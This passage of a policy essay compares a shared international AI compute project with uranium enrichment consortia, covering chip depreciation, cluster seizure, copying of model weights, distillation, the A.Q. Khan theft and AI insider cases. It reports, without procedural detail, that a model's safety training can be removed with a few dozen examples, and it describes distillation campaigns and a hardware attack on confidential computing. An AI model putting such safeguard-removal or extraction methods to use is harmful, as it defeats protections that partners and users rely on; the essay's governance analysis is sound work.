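| 3-fold (AI computing in 2025) | 0.4% | 67% |
| 2.5-fold (latest measured rate) | 0.6% | 60% |
| 1.5-fold (an imagined slowdown) | 3.0% | 33% |
| 1.02-fold (enrichment) | 9.4% | 2% |

The last column leaves out replacements for chips that break or that the owners retire, so the real figures would be a little higher.

The slowdown in the third row is quite possible. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and Epoch AI warns that continued rapid growth is not guaranteed after 2026. Even with that slowdown, a cluster that received no new equipment would lose 70 percent of its share in three years.

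A single site falls behind the largest one even faster. If the capacity of the largest site recorded by Epoch AI kept doubling every seven months, a cluster that matched it on opening day would, three years later, have about a thirty-fifth of the capacity of the largest site at that time.

Some harms, though, don't depend on how a cluster compares with its rivals. A centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year in 1990 could still do so today, however many plants other countries have built since. An old cluster also keeps its computing power, and its owner can do more with the same chips as training methods improve. A government that wants to overpower rivals with AI of their own would probably need new hardware, but someone who wants to tamper with a model the partners already rely on would not.

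### When partners have to keep paying

Eurodif's owners decided once to pay for a plant, whereas the owners of an AI cluster would have to decide every year or so whether to pay for new equipment, and any partner could decline each time.

A partner could easily stop paying for new chips, since it wouldn't have to break the treaty or find a buyer for its shares. Suppose a country owns 20 percent of a cluster and stops paying, while the others expand the cluster 2.5-fold a year. The country's old chips would make up 8 percent of the capacity after one year and about 3 percent after two. For practical purposes the country would have left, and its old chips would soon have been worth little anyway.

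This could restrain the others, because a partner that dislikes how they use the cluster can withhold its money at the next round. But the threat works only if the money is hard to replace, so it gives the most protection to the partner that needs it least. In Forethought's design, the United States could probably cover the gap if all eight smaller founders refused to pay for their combined 15 percent, but the project would be unlikely to survive if the United States refused to pay.

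The short useful life of AI chips also means each owner has less at stake. An owner that expects to write off its chips within a few years gives up much less by breaking the rules than one with a plant that will run until 2050.

Courts are slow, so they would be little help in recovering a stake in a cluster. When Iran's long dispute with France over the Eurodif enrichment plant ended, the plant still had about 20 years left to run. By contrast, if a host seized a cluster with 10 percent of the world's computing capacity and a tribunal ordered its return after three years, the owners would get back only 0.6 percent of world capacity, and the host would have used the cluster during the years when it mattered most.

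A treaty could require members to commit money several rounds ahead, but the sums would grow quickly. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically given about 30 percent more computing for the money each year, so additions that grow 2.5-fold a year would still cost about 1.9 times as much each year. The bill in the fifth year would be more than 13 times the first. Few finance ministries would agree to that, and a consortium that settled for slower growth would have to accept a falling share of total computing power.

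### What a seized cluster is worth

The need for renewal also makes a cluster less valuable to anyone who seizes it. A host government that did so would get a building, a grid connection and cooling equipment, all of which last a long time. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* assumes that the power equipment at Jean Zay lasts 25 years and the cooling equipment 20. The government would also get chips that work for at least five years. But without new chips, the cluster's computing power relative to the rest of the world's would fall to 40 percent of its level at the time of seizure after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

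The partners that control parts of the chip supply could therefore refuse to sell to a government that took over the cluster, and the refusal would do more harm each year. Urenco's owners have no such leverage over a government that takes a finished plant, because the centrifuges will keep working for longer than most governments stay in power. The four founders that Forethought chose for their place in the chip supply chain might have more influence over the United States through their supplies than through their votes.

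China gives some idea of how effective withholding chips can be, because American export controls have kept the best ones from it for several years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of Colossus 2, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The data centre runs on Huawei's own chips. Epoch AI's record stood at that level in September 2024, so Horinger is a little over two years behind. This is only one site, but it suggests that a determined buyer without the best chips falls behind but keeps building. Most countries that might host a shared cluster couldn't make their own chips as China does, so they would fall further behind.

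A refusal to sell chips hardly matters in the first few months, though, and a host that planned ahead could wait for a large delivery before seizing the cluster. Many chips are in transit or in crates at any time. Epoch AI estimates that if chips take about three months from sale to operation, only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. Suppliers can do little to stop a host that needs only half a year to get what it wants.

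The most ambitious designs have a less obvious weakness. A seized cluster loses its advantage only because others keep building, and MAGIC and Forethought's design would both restrict large training runs elsewhere. If such limits also slowed the growth of computing outside the project, g would be closer to 1, and a host that seized the only frontier cluster could stay ahead for years while the others rebuilt. Under the Blueprint's partnership, by contrast, American and Chinese companies would keep building outside the project, so a member that seized one of its sites would soon have an ordinary cluster.

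Refusing to sell chips also doesn't stop the seizer from running a model whose weights it trained or took before the break. It can use the hardware it already has, and old hardware is rather good at running finished models. Ornn calculates that an A100 at full use generates text from one open model for $0.12 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $0.27 for the newer H100. The figures come from different test setups, so the exact ratio is doubtful. Still, chips too old to train a frontier model could run a stolen one for years.

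## Weights can be copied, enriched uranium cannot

A host could run the partners' model on old chips with just a copy of the weights, without seizing the cluster. Economists call a good rival if one holder's possession of it excludes everyone else's. Enriched uranium is rival because a cylinder of it can be in only one country's store at a time. Weights are non-rival, so nine governments can hold and run the same model at once without taking anything from each other.

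Nuclear programmes also had non-rival goods, such as bomb designs. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a design has often not been enough for a country to obtain a bomb. Weights give their holder much more, since someone who obtains them can skip the training run and needs only moderate expertise to use them.

### Counting uranium

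Inspectors look for missing uranium with a simple sum, which they work out for each accounting period:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The part in brackets is what the plant should have left, and the closing stock is what the operator measures. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 tonnes of uranium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 120 tonnes left. If someone has stolen 5 tonnes, the operator will find only 115, and the formula will show 5 tonnes unaccounted for.

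The material accounts at a real enrichment plant never balance exactly, because every measurement of bulk material has some error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 percent, which is roughly a tonne in this example. A theft of 5 tonnes would stand out, but a theft of half a tonne might not, so the agency also uses seals and cameras.

If a facility handles only separate, countable items, the balance should be exactly zero, and the IAEA treats any other figure as a sign of trouble. A model file is also a countable item, but the method does not detect copying. A data centre that starts and ends the year with one file has a balance of zero, even if a hundred people copied the file in between.

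Copying model weights leaves the original intact, so anyone protecting them has to monitor access and transfers instead of taking inventory, for example by logging who opens the file and how much data leaves the building. An inspector who overlooks a uranium shortfall can still find it at the next inventory, but an unnoticed copy of the weights leaves no shortfall to find. The operator also usually keeps the logs, which makes them unreliable evidence if the operator is the one stealing the weights.

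### How long copying takes

A model with two trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending the file takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second. An employee could also carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, whereas moving five tonnes of uranium takes lifting gear and a lorry.

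### What a copy needs

A copy of a model's weights is useless without chips to run it. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each the file is 2.8 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 35 chips. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a user would need five servers, or 40 chips. At the prices given earlier, these would cost about $1.2 million to buy or $110 an hour to rent.

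Any government and many companies could afford the hardware to run one copy of the model. One copy might be enough for a team of hackers, but a partner that wanted to replace the consortium's service for a whole country would still need a large stock of chips.

Whoever copied the weights would also need people who could run the model. Moonshot AI's page lists the commands for starting Kimi with standard software, but a stolen model might depend on private software that the thief doesn't have. This would hinder an outside thief more than a partner whose engineers helped build the model and took their know-how home.

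The copy would also fall behind, because its holder wouldn't receive the project's later models. The holder could try to stay at the frontier by improving the copy, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that laboratories short of computing power are unlikely to find new methods faster than those with plenty, and that many of the most notable advances came from the laboratories with the most. The copy would still have the capabilities it had on the day of the theft, which are enough for some kinds of misuse.

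A member that wants to misuse the shared model may even find a copy more useful than the original. Partners might train the model to refuse certain requests, such as helping one member spy on another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for under 20 cents. The models in that experiment are now old, but Gomes also cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples could still remove such safeguards within minutes. The other partners might notice a member doing this on the shared cluster, but they would have no chance to notice if the member used its own chips.

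### Learning from a model's answers

A partner without access to the weights can still learn from the model's answers. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests, records the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported far larger numbers, including 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

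In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the U.S. agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of the firms' AI development.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a Chinese expert who attributed an earlier accusation against Alibaba to American anxiety about losing technological dominance. Tian added that the whole industry uses distillation.

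The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* provides some separate evidence that the practice exists. It found Chinese research papers that describe deliberate efforts to distil the step-by-step reasoning of leading models. It is less clear how much distillation helps. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank that worries about the practice, concedes that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show that distillation narrowed it.

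Two technical commentaries express doubt that distillation matters as much as the agencies believe. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusations, estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But it adds that training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse. The best models also need reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its own attempts, and a developer needs its own chips to generate those attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that answers from a frontier model give a useful head start in reasoning, but says Chinese laboratories probably wouldn't slow down much without them.

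Both commentaries came out before the September figures. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Interconnects assumed for the others, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times the earlier estimate. The sceptics may still be right, because more answers don't replace reinforcement learning, but their argument that the quantities are small no longer holds for Alibaba.

Eurodif protected its enrichment technology by sharing fuel but not know-how. Distillation weakens this kind of protection for an AI cluster, because a member that can only send requests can still learn something by training its own model on the answers. It wouldn't need fraudulent accounts to collect them. If a government's 100,000 employees each asked 20 questions a day, they would generate two million exchanges a day, compared with nearly three million at the peak of Alibaba's campaign.

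The operator could limit each member's requests or show only a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning, but some of the companies it accuses found ways to recover it. A member would also need a large cluster of its own to turn the answers into a good model, which is a more reliable limit. Giving members only query access therefore still protects the consortium fairly well against those that lack such a cluster.

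### Guarding stored weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. They recommended, among other measures, keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and encrypting the weights even while chips are using them.

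Developers have since adopted some of this. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At 10 megabits a second, for example, the two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to send, which gives guards time to notice. The limit does not stop an operator that can lift it, or someone who carries the weights out on a drive.

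Encryption during use is more promising for a consortium, because in principle it also protects the weights from the people who run the machines. The chip keeps the weights in a protected area that even an administrator can't read. It has to prove that it is genuine and running approved software before the owners release the key. Gomes recommends this kind of hardware protection against model extraction, but notes that older hardware is an obstacle. Nvidia first built it into the H100, so A100s, which are still good at running finished models, don't have it.

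Encryption gives partners decent protection against a dishonest administrator but much less against the host state. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted the secret keys that processors use to prove they are genuine. They could then make an unprotected Nvidia chip pass as a protected one. A remote hacker can't carry out this attack, but a host government could do so by sending soldiers into the building.

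### What a departing partner can keep

If a country leaves an enrichment consortium, the other members can ask for their uranium back, and inspectors can check that every cylinder has arrived. If a country leaves an AI consortium with a copy of the weights, it can return the drive and keep a duplicate. It can promise to delete everything, but nobody can verify that, because the country would have to prove that no copy exists anywhere. The remaining members can change the passwords and stop sending new models, but they can't alter or recall a file on the departing country's hardware.

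Forethought's draft treaty makes the project the legal owner of its models but has no clause on withdrawal or expulsion. Such a clause would be worth adding, mainly because it would give the remaining members grounds for sanctions if a former member was later found with a copy of the weights. In practice, preventing copying depends on limiting what members receive before they leave. A member that had only sent requests to the models would leave with the answers and any models it had trained on them. A member that held one encrypted piece of the weights, as Forethought proposes for the founders, could not use that piece alone. It is harder to stop a member that hosts the cluster from taking a copy, because the complete model has to be in the chips' memory to run.

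Copying can also protect the partners from being shut out. If every member of an AI consortium had a working copy of the model, no host could leave the others in the position of Iran, which never got its uranium from Eurodif. But each member could also use its copy as it liked, so the owners have to weigh the risk of being locked out against the risk of a partner misusing the model on its own.

Storing more copies of a model also raises the risk of theft by outsiders. If nine countries divide a uranium stockpile equally, a thief who breaks into one store gets a ninth of it, whereas a thief who breaks into any one of nine sites holding copies of a model gets the whole model. Suppose each site has a 2 percent chance of theft per year, independent of the others. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent with one site and 60 percent with nine. The 2 percent figure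 is made up for illustration, and real thieves would raise the risk further by targeting the member with the weakest security.

More owners don't have to mean more copies, however. Nine governments could own a model that runs at two well-guarded sites, which would leave fewer places where the weights could be stolen than if a company ran its model in a dozen data centres. Forethought expects that an international project could be harder to secure than a purely American one because more parties are involved, but that government involvement could make it more secure than a private company's project. That seems right as long as the governments accept votes and access to the model without each insisting on a copy at home.

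## Theft by insiders: A.Q. Khan and leaks from AI firms

Guarding a model's weights does little against an employee who learns how to produce them. A.Q. Khan, an insider, stole Urenco's centrifuge designs within five years of its founding, even though he wasn't supposed to see most of them.

### How Khan got in

Abdul Qadeer Khan grew up in Bhopal, moved to Pakistan at sixteen and studied engineering in Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In May 1972 he took a job as a metallurgist at FDO, a technical consultancy in Amsterdam. FDO belonged to a contractor of Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco, so Khan never worked for Urenco itself. The fullest account is in Albright's *Peddling Peril*, which draws on a classified Dutch report of 1979.

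Under Urenco's rules, Khan needed special permission from the Joint Committee to see classified centrifuge information because he wasn't British, Dutch or German. FDO avoided asking for it by promising that he would stick to metallurgy and see only material below the level at which the rule applied. The Dutch security service, the BVD, looked into him and found nothing suspicious. An official then cleared him for low-level Dutch information, but not for any from Britain or Germany. According to the 1979 report, it was "highly unlikely" that the Dutch economics ministry would have approved the job if FDO had described it properly.

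Khan's clearance had almost no effect on what he saw. He was friendly and helpful, and people across the project came to treat him as their materials expert. FDO and UCN had no procedure for keeping documents away from someone without the right clearance. In 1974 FDO had more German documents than it could handle, and asked Khan to help translate them because he was fluent in German and Dutch. The work took him into the "brain box", a temporary building beside the Almelo plant that held scores of secret designs and manufacturing papers. FDO even let his wife translate classified documents, although she had no clearance.

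### What he took

Khan obtained detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges and a German one, the G2. He also learned about a more advanced Dutch machine and probably a more advanced German one. The secret report, quoted by the Dutch radio programme Argos (2004), concluded that he could have gathered everything FDO knew about centrifuges.

Khan's list of suppliers may have been worth as much as the drawings. Pakistani industry couldn't make the parts, and he later wrote that trying to do so would have ended the project early on. Pakistan instead bought its plant piece by piece from European firms, many of which Khan had visited for FDO.

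It isn't clear when Khan began spying for Pakistan. By his own account, India's 1974 nuclear test prompted him. He wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, that September and met him in December. Urenco officials suspected that Pakistan had recruited him earlier, though the Dutch investigators thought it unlikely that Pakistan had planted him from the start.

### What the Dutch authorities knew

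Suppliers noticed signs of the theft before any security officer did. In August 1975 a Pakistani diplomat, posing as an employee of a Belgian nuclear company, asked a manufacturer for a frequency converter, which keeps a centrifuge at exactly the right speed. The manufacturer grew suspicious because this type existed only because Urenco had needed it, and UCN heard about the request. That autumn a French company received an order from the Pakistani embassy in Brussels that was clearly based on a particular UCN report, and UCN connected it to Khan. UCN staff then overheard him asking suppliers odd questions at a trade fair in Basel.

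UCN went to the economics ministry, where the minister, Ruud Lubbers, decided not to have Khan arrested. Lubbers later said he hadn't been thinking about proliferation and had mainly feared that American and Japanese competitors would get Urenco's secrets. FDO moved Khan to a less sensitive job and BVD agents followed him, but he had become careful and they found no clear evidence.

Khan left with his family "on holiday" on 15 December 1975 and resigned by letter the next month. FDO sent him a friendly reference. (Lubbers claimed decades later that Washington had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone. The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands at the time denied it to Albright.)

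The Dutch government didn't investigate what Khan could have taken, and it didn't warn Britain or West Germany, although the treaty obliged it to. Shortly before leaving, Khan had asked the Dutch firm Van Doorne's Transmissie about special steel tubes. A declassified cable from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, relays a report that the firm shipped 6,200 tubes to Pakistan in 1976 without an export licence. A warning to suppliers in January 1976 might have stopped the export.

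German television made the affair public in 1979. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had kept quiet for four years, and Margaret Thatcher replied that she had made her concern "very clear" to the Dutch prime minister, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W* (1980). The Dutch parliament got a censored report that left out the most advanced centrifuge, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive site on nuclear power. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. The Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) reports that an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality and that there was no retrial.

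### From drawings to weapon-grade uranium

Khan later dated Pakistan's first enrichment of uranium to April 1978 and its first weapon-grade uranium to early 1983. He had reason to make his laboratory look fast, so these dates may be a little early. If they are right, Pakistan first enriched uranium a little over two years after he left the Netherlands and first produced weapon-grade uranium after about seven.

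Even with complete drawings, Pakistan still needed uranium hexafluoride, which is hard to make and handle. It also needed steel that few firms produced and machinists who could shape it. Even very good machinists spoiled many of the bellows, the parts that keep a long rotor from breaking as it gains speed. Pakistan started with a Dutch design because the German one was harder to build.

Boer, vd Keur and colleagues (2004), in *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology*, trace the export of the designs from Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya made its first purchase in 1997, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, and got parts for at least 220 centrifuges that resembled Urenco's first model. The stolen design was still valuable to a buyer more than twenty years after it was made.

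### Whether joint ownership was to blame

The partnership clearly made the theft bigger. FDO had German documents only because the Dutch and Germans were working together, so carelessness at one office in Amsterdam exposed the secrets of both countries. The partnership may also have slowed the response. Albright thinks Lubbers probably worried about how the British and Germans would react, and a purely national programme would have no partners to worry about.

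But the first centrifuge Pakistan built was a Dutch design, and Khan worked for FDO, a Dutch contractor to a Dutch company. A Dutch programme without partners would probably have hired him too and lost the same design. It might have lost it more easily, because the rule that FDO sidestepped came from the consortium.

National programmes leaked as well, even in a state as secretive as the Soviet Union. The bellows was a Russian invention. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer captured by Soviet forces in 1945, worked on Soviet centrifuges until 1953 and took what he had learned to the West after his release in 1956. His knowledge greatly improved European centrifuges, and Urenco's technology owed a good deal to it.

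Pakistan might also have built a centrifuge plant without Khan, but later. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes American research which found that even a fairly undeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant for weapons, but would need foreign help to do it quickly. So joint ownership probably made the leak worse but did not cause it.

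Urenco's governments tightened security after Khan's theft. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, describe today's enrichment plants as "black boxes". The centrifuge maker ETC keeps the designs, and the company that runs a plant isn't supposed to know what is inside the machines, though a few regulators and construction staff see more. Since at least the mid-1990s, the partners have also shared one system of data protection, backed by their police and counterintelligence services. The same article mentions that Iraq obtained Urenco's technology too. German engineers helped Iraq in the late 1980s, and a rule about foreigners would not have caught them.

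### Three ways for AI know-how to leave

Khan took papers, remembered what he had read and changed employers, all at the same time. In AI, these three things usually happen separately, and the law treats them very differently.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account, according to the American Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents covered Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that turns thousands of chips into a single training machine. The 2024 indictment alleged that Ding pasted the text into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded those. While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese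 start-up and then founded another. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge upheld the theft convictions and on 1 September sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. The State Department has also sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google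 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding's lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The case therefore provides little evidence of how fast a thief can put AI secrets to use. It does show that a feeble thief could keep copying for eleven months at one of the world's most technically capable companies, and more competent thieves may never appear in court records.

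On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which says the recorder was installed about two days earlier and that people regularly discuss proprietary research and product plans in the room. On 9 October, federal agents arrested an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting oral communications.

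In late November a judge allowed the defendant's release on a $1 million bond, with the trial due to begin in January 2027. 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's, includes the defence's claim that prosecutors admitted they had no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia, his home country. Prosecutors object that the defence has no basis for treating their investigation as finished. Nobody has proved a theft or any government's involvement. Still, a recorder in a meeting room can pick up a research plan without anyone opening a file, so the access logs that protect weights wouldn't show it.

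Lawful job changes probably move more know-how than theft or leaks, though nobody seems to have measured it. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. A researcher who changes companies may not take files or disclose trade secrets. But she will still remember which experiments failed, much as Gernot Zippe remembered centrifuge designs after he left the Soviet Union. Her old employer would struggle to prove that a rival's better model came from her memory rather than the rival's own work.

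### How soon a stolen idea becomes useful

The delay between theft and use depends on what the thief still has to build. The centrifuge times in the table come from Khan's case, and the others are rough estimates.

| What leaves | What the taker still needs | Time until it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge designs | Special steel, precision parts, uranium hexafluoride, a plant | Over 2 years to enrich at all, about 7 to reach weapon grade |
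| AI chip designs | Engineers to adapt them and an advanced chip factory | Years |
| Software that links thousands of chips | A large cluster of similar chips | Months |
| A training method | A cluster and a skilled team | Weeks to months |

Ding's documents fall mostly in the two middle rows, so even a more determined thief would have needed a lot of money and hardware to use them.

Training methods are quicker to use because they are mostly changes to code. A team can try one on a small model within days and put it into its next large run. In one public example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. DeepSeek published a comparable model and its method four months later, in January 2025, and nobody has shown that it needed a stolen document to do so. Four months is only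 a rough measurement, because DeepSeek already had the chips and the people and may have started work before OpenAI's release.

Stealing a method can also save building time, but only for a thief who owns a cluster. If the method halves the computing needed for a given result, stealing it is like doubling the thief's number of chips. If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling takes log 2 / log 2.5 ≈ 0.76 years, so the theft saves about nine months of building.

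AI methods also lose their value sooner. Libya could still use a centrifuge design from the early 1970s, but a training trick loses most of its competitive value once rivals find it themselves or something better replaces it. A joint AI project therefore has to keep its secrets for less time than Urenco did, but has much less time to react if one leaks.

It would also get fewer clues. Khan came under suspicion because Pakistan ordered parts that hardly anyone else had a reason to buy. A laboratory that uses a stolen training method doesn't have to order anything, because it runs different code on the chips it already has.

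### Staffing a joint AI project

Background checks on new staff would not have been enough in any of these cases. The BVD found nothing on Khan in 1972, and if his own story is true, there was nothing to find until India's test two years later. Ding had worked at Google for three years before he started copying. A joint project would have to repeat its checks and, more usefully, watch for changes in behaviour, such as an engineer starting to open files unrelated to her work.

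Vetting can also fail when it relies on the organization that wants the person. FDO wanted its metallurgist, so it described the job in the way most likely to get him cleared. In the wartime atomic bomb project, the Americans similarly relied on British assurances about Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. A joint AI project should therefore take vetting decisions away from the employer and let every partner's security service raise objections, including about contractors' staff. However, a government could use these objections to keep a rival's best people out.

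Insiders from member states are a harder problem. Urenco's rule covered foreigners, but the person taking secrets home from a joint AI project may be a citizen of a member state, acting with that state's full approval. A member state with its own national laboratory and a large cluster could rotate engineers through the project for a year each and collect the methods legally, unless the rules forbid it. Vetting can't stop this, because the engineers' own government would vouch for them. A waiting period before departing staff join another AI laboratory might help. Methods age so fast that even nine or twelve months would remove much of their value, and the founding treaty could impose the wait where ordinary employment law would not.

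Separating access would have done more to hinder Khan than a better background check, because his clearance was already low and nobody enforced its limits. Software can enforce such limits far more strictly than was possible with paper files in 1974. The project could open each part of the training code only to those working on it, and require a second person's approval for bulk downloads. Urenco's black boxes would also work fairly well for the staff who run the buildings and replace broken chips, since they don't need to know how the model learns. Researchers who design a training run, however, have to understand how the data, code and hardware fit together, so a project that divides their work too finely will fall behind companies that don't. A core group will always know nearly everything and could leave with that knowledge, so the practical aim is to keep the group small.

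Khan's case does not justify keeping foreigners out. His colleague Frits Veerman told his superiors of his suspicions, and they ignored him. Veerman was Dutch, as were the firm, the ministry and the security service that preferred to keep the matter quiet. A British or German engineer could have told her own government. For that to work in an AI project, staff need the right to report to their own governments, and the security logs should go to all the partners at once. Otherwise the partner that hired the thief decides when the others find out, and a delay of a few months may give someone stealing a training method all the time they need.

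## Telling permitted use from forbidden use

An engineer can report misuse to her government only if she recognises it. How easily she can recognise it depends on distinguishability, meaning how well an outside observer can tell permitted use from forbidden use without seeing everything. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies the term to the line between civilian and military AI, but partners could draw the line elsewhere, for example between approved and unapproved training runs.

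### Inspecting an enrichment plant

At an enrichment plant, the enrichment level separates permitted use from forbidden use. The operator declares the highest level it will produce, perhaps 5 percent, and inspectors take small samples of the gas to a laboratory, which measures the share of uranium-235. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, because handling uranium hexafluoride nearly always releases a little of it, which settles as invisible particles that the laboratory can measure one at a time. An operator could move a suspicious cylinder before a visit but would find it very hard to remove these particles from a whole hall.

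Rearranged pipes are another sign of forbidden use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA compares a plant's layout with the design the state declared, during and after construction. Short-notice visits give the operator less time to hide any changes.

Both methods worked at Fordow in Iran. During an unannounced visit in January 2023, inspectors noticed that the operator had connected two cascades in a way it hadn't declared. Samples they took the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation. The inspectors couldn't disprove that, but they could see that the plant had departed from its declaration without knowing anyone's intentions.

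However, an isotope ratio identifies a substance but not its purpose, so it can't show whether British uranium is meant for submarines or bombs. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw uranium from safeguards while using it to power a submarine. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have been negotiating with the agency over what inspectors could still check.

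CERN is a much easier case. Its largest ring holds only about a billionth of a gram of protons at a time, in vacuum pipes deep underground, and the protons can't be aimed at an enemy. An accelerator can in principle make plutonium by bombarding uranium, but CERN's beam is too thin for that. The exception is CERN's computer centre, which could run almost any program and so resembles an AI cluster more than the accelerators do.

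### Three kinds of workload

An AI cluster has nothing like an isotope ratio, because nearly every job on it consists of multiplying tables of numbers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues acknowledge that detailed data on how the hardware is running often can't show what type of job it is, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

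Large training runs are the easiest to spot, because they keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. Their size is also easy to calculate:

computation = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak does about 10^26 operations in 30 days. It would need more than nine months to reach the limit of 10^27 that Forethought's design sets for training outside the project.

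The purpose of training is much harder to see. Suppose a developer wants a model that finds flaws in software. The developer gives it programs to attack and rewards it whenever it makes one crash or leak data. The training can be the same whether the developer means to repair the flaws or to break into other people's computers. A partner who read all the code and data would learn only that the model is good at finding flaws. The difference appears afterwards, in whether the developer reports the flaws to the software's maker.

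Adjusting a finished model takes far less computing. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so adjusting 100 billion parameters on ten million tokens takes 6 × 10^18 operations, or about half an hour on one eight-chip server.

A government might fine-tune a model on records of where people travel and whom they meet. A health ministry could do this to predict who will catch an infection, and a security ministry to predict who will join a protest. The two jobs look the same from outside. Inspecting the training data would help tell them apart in this case, because the health model learns from diagnoses and the security model from arrests. But the health model also learns who meets whom, so the security ministry could use it without further training.

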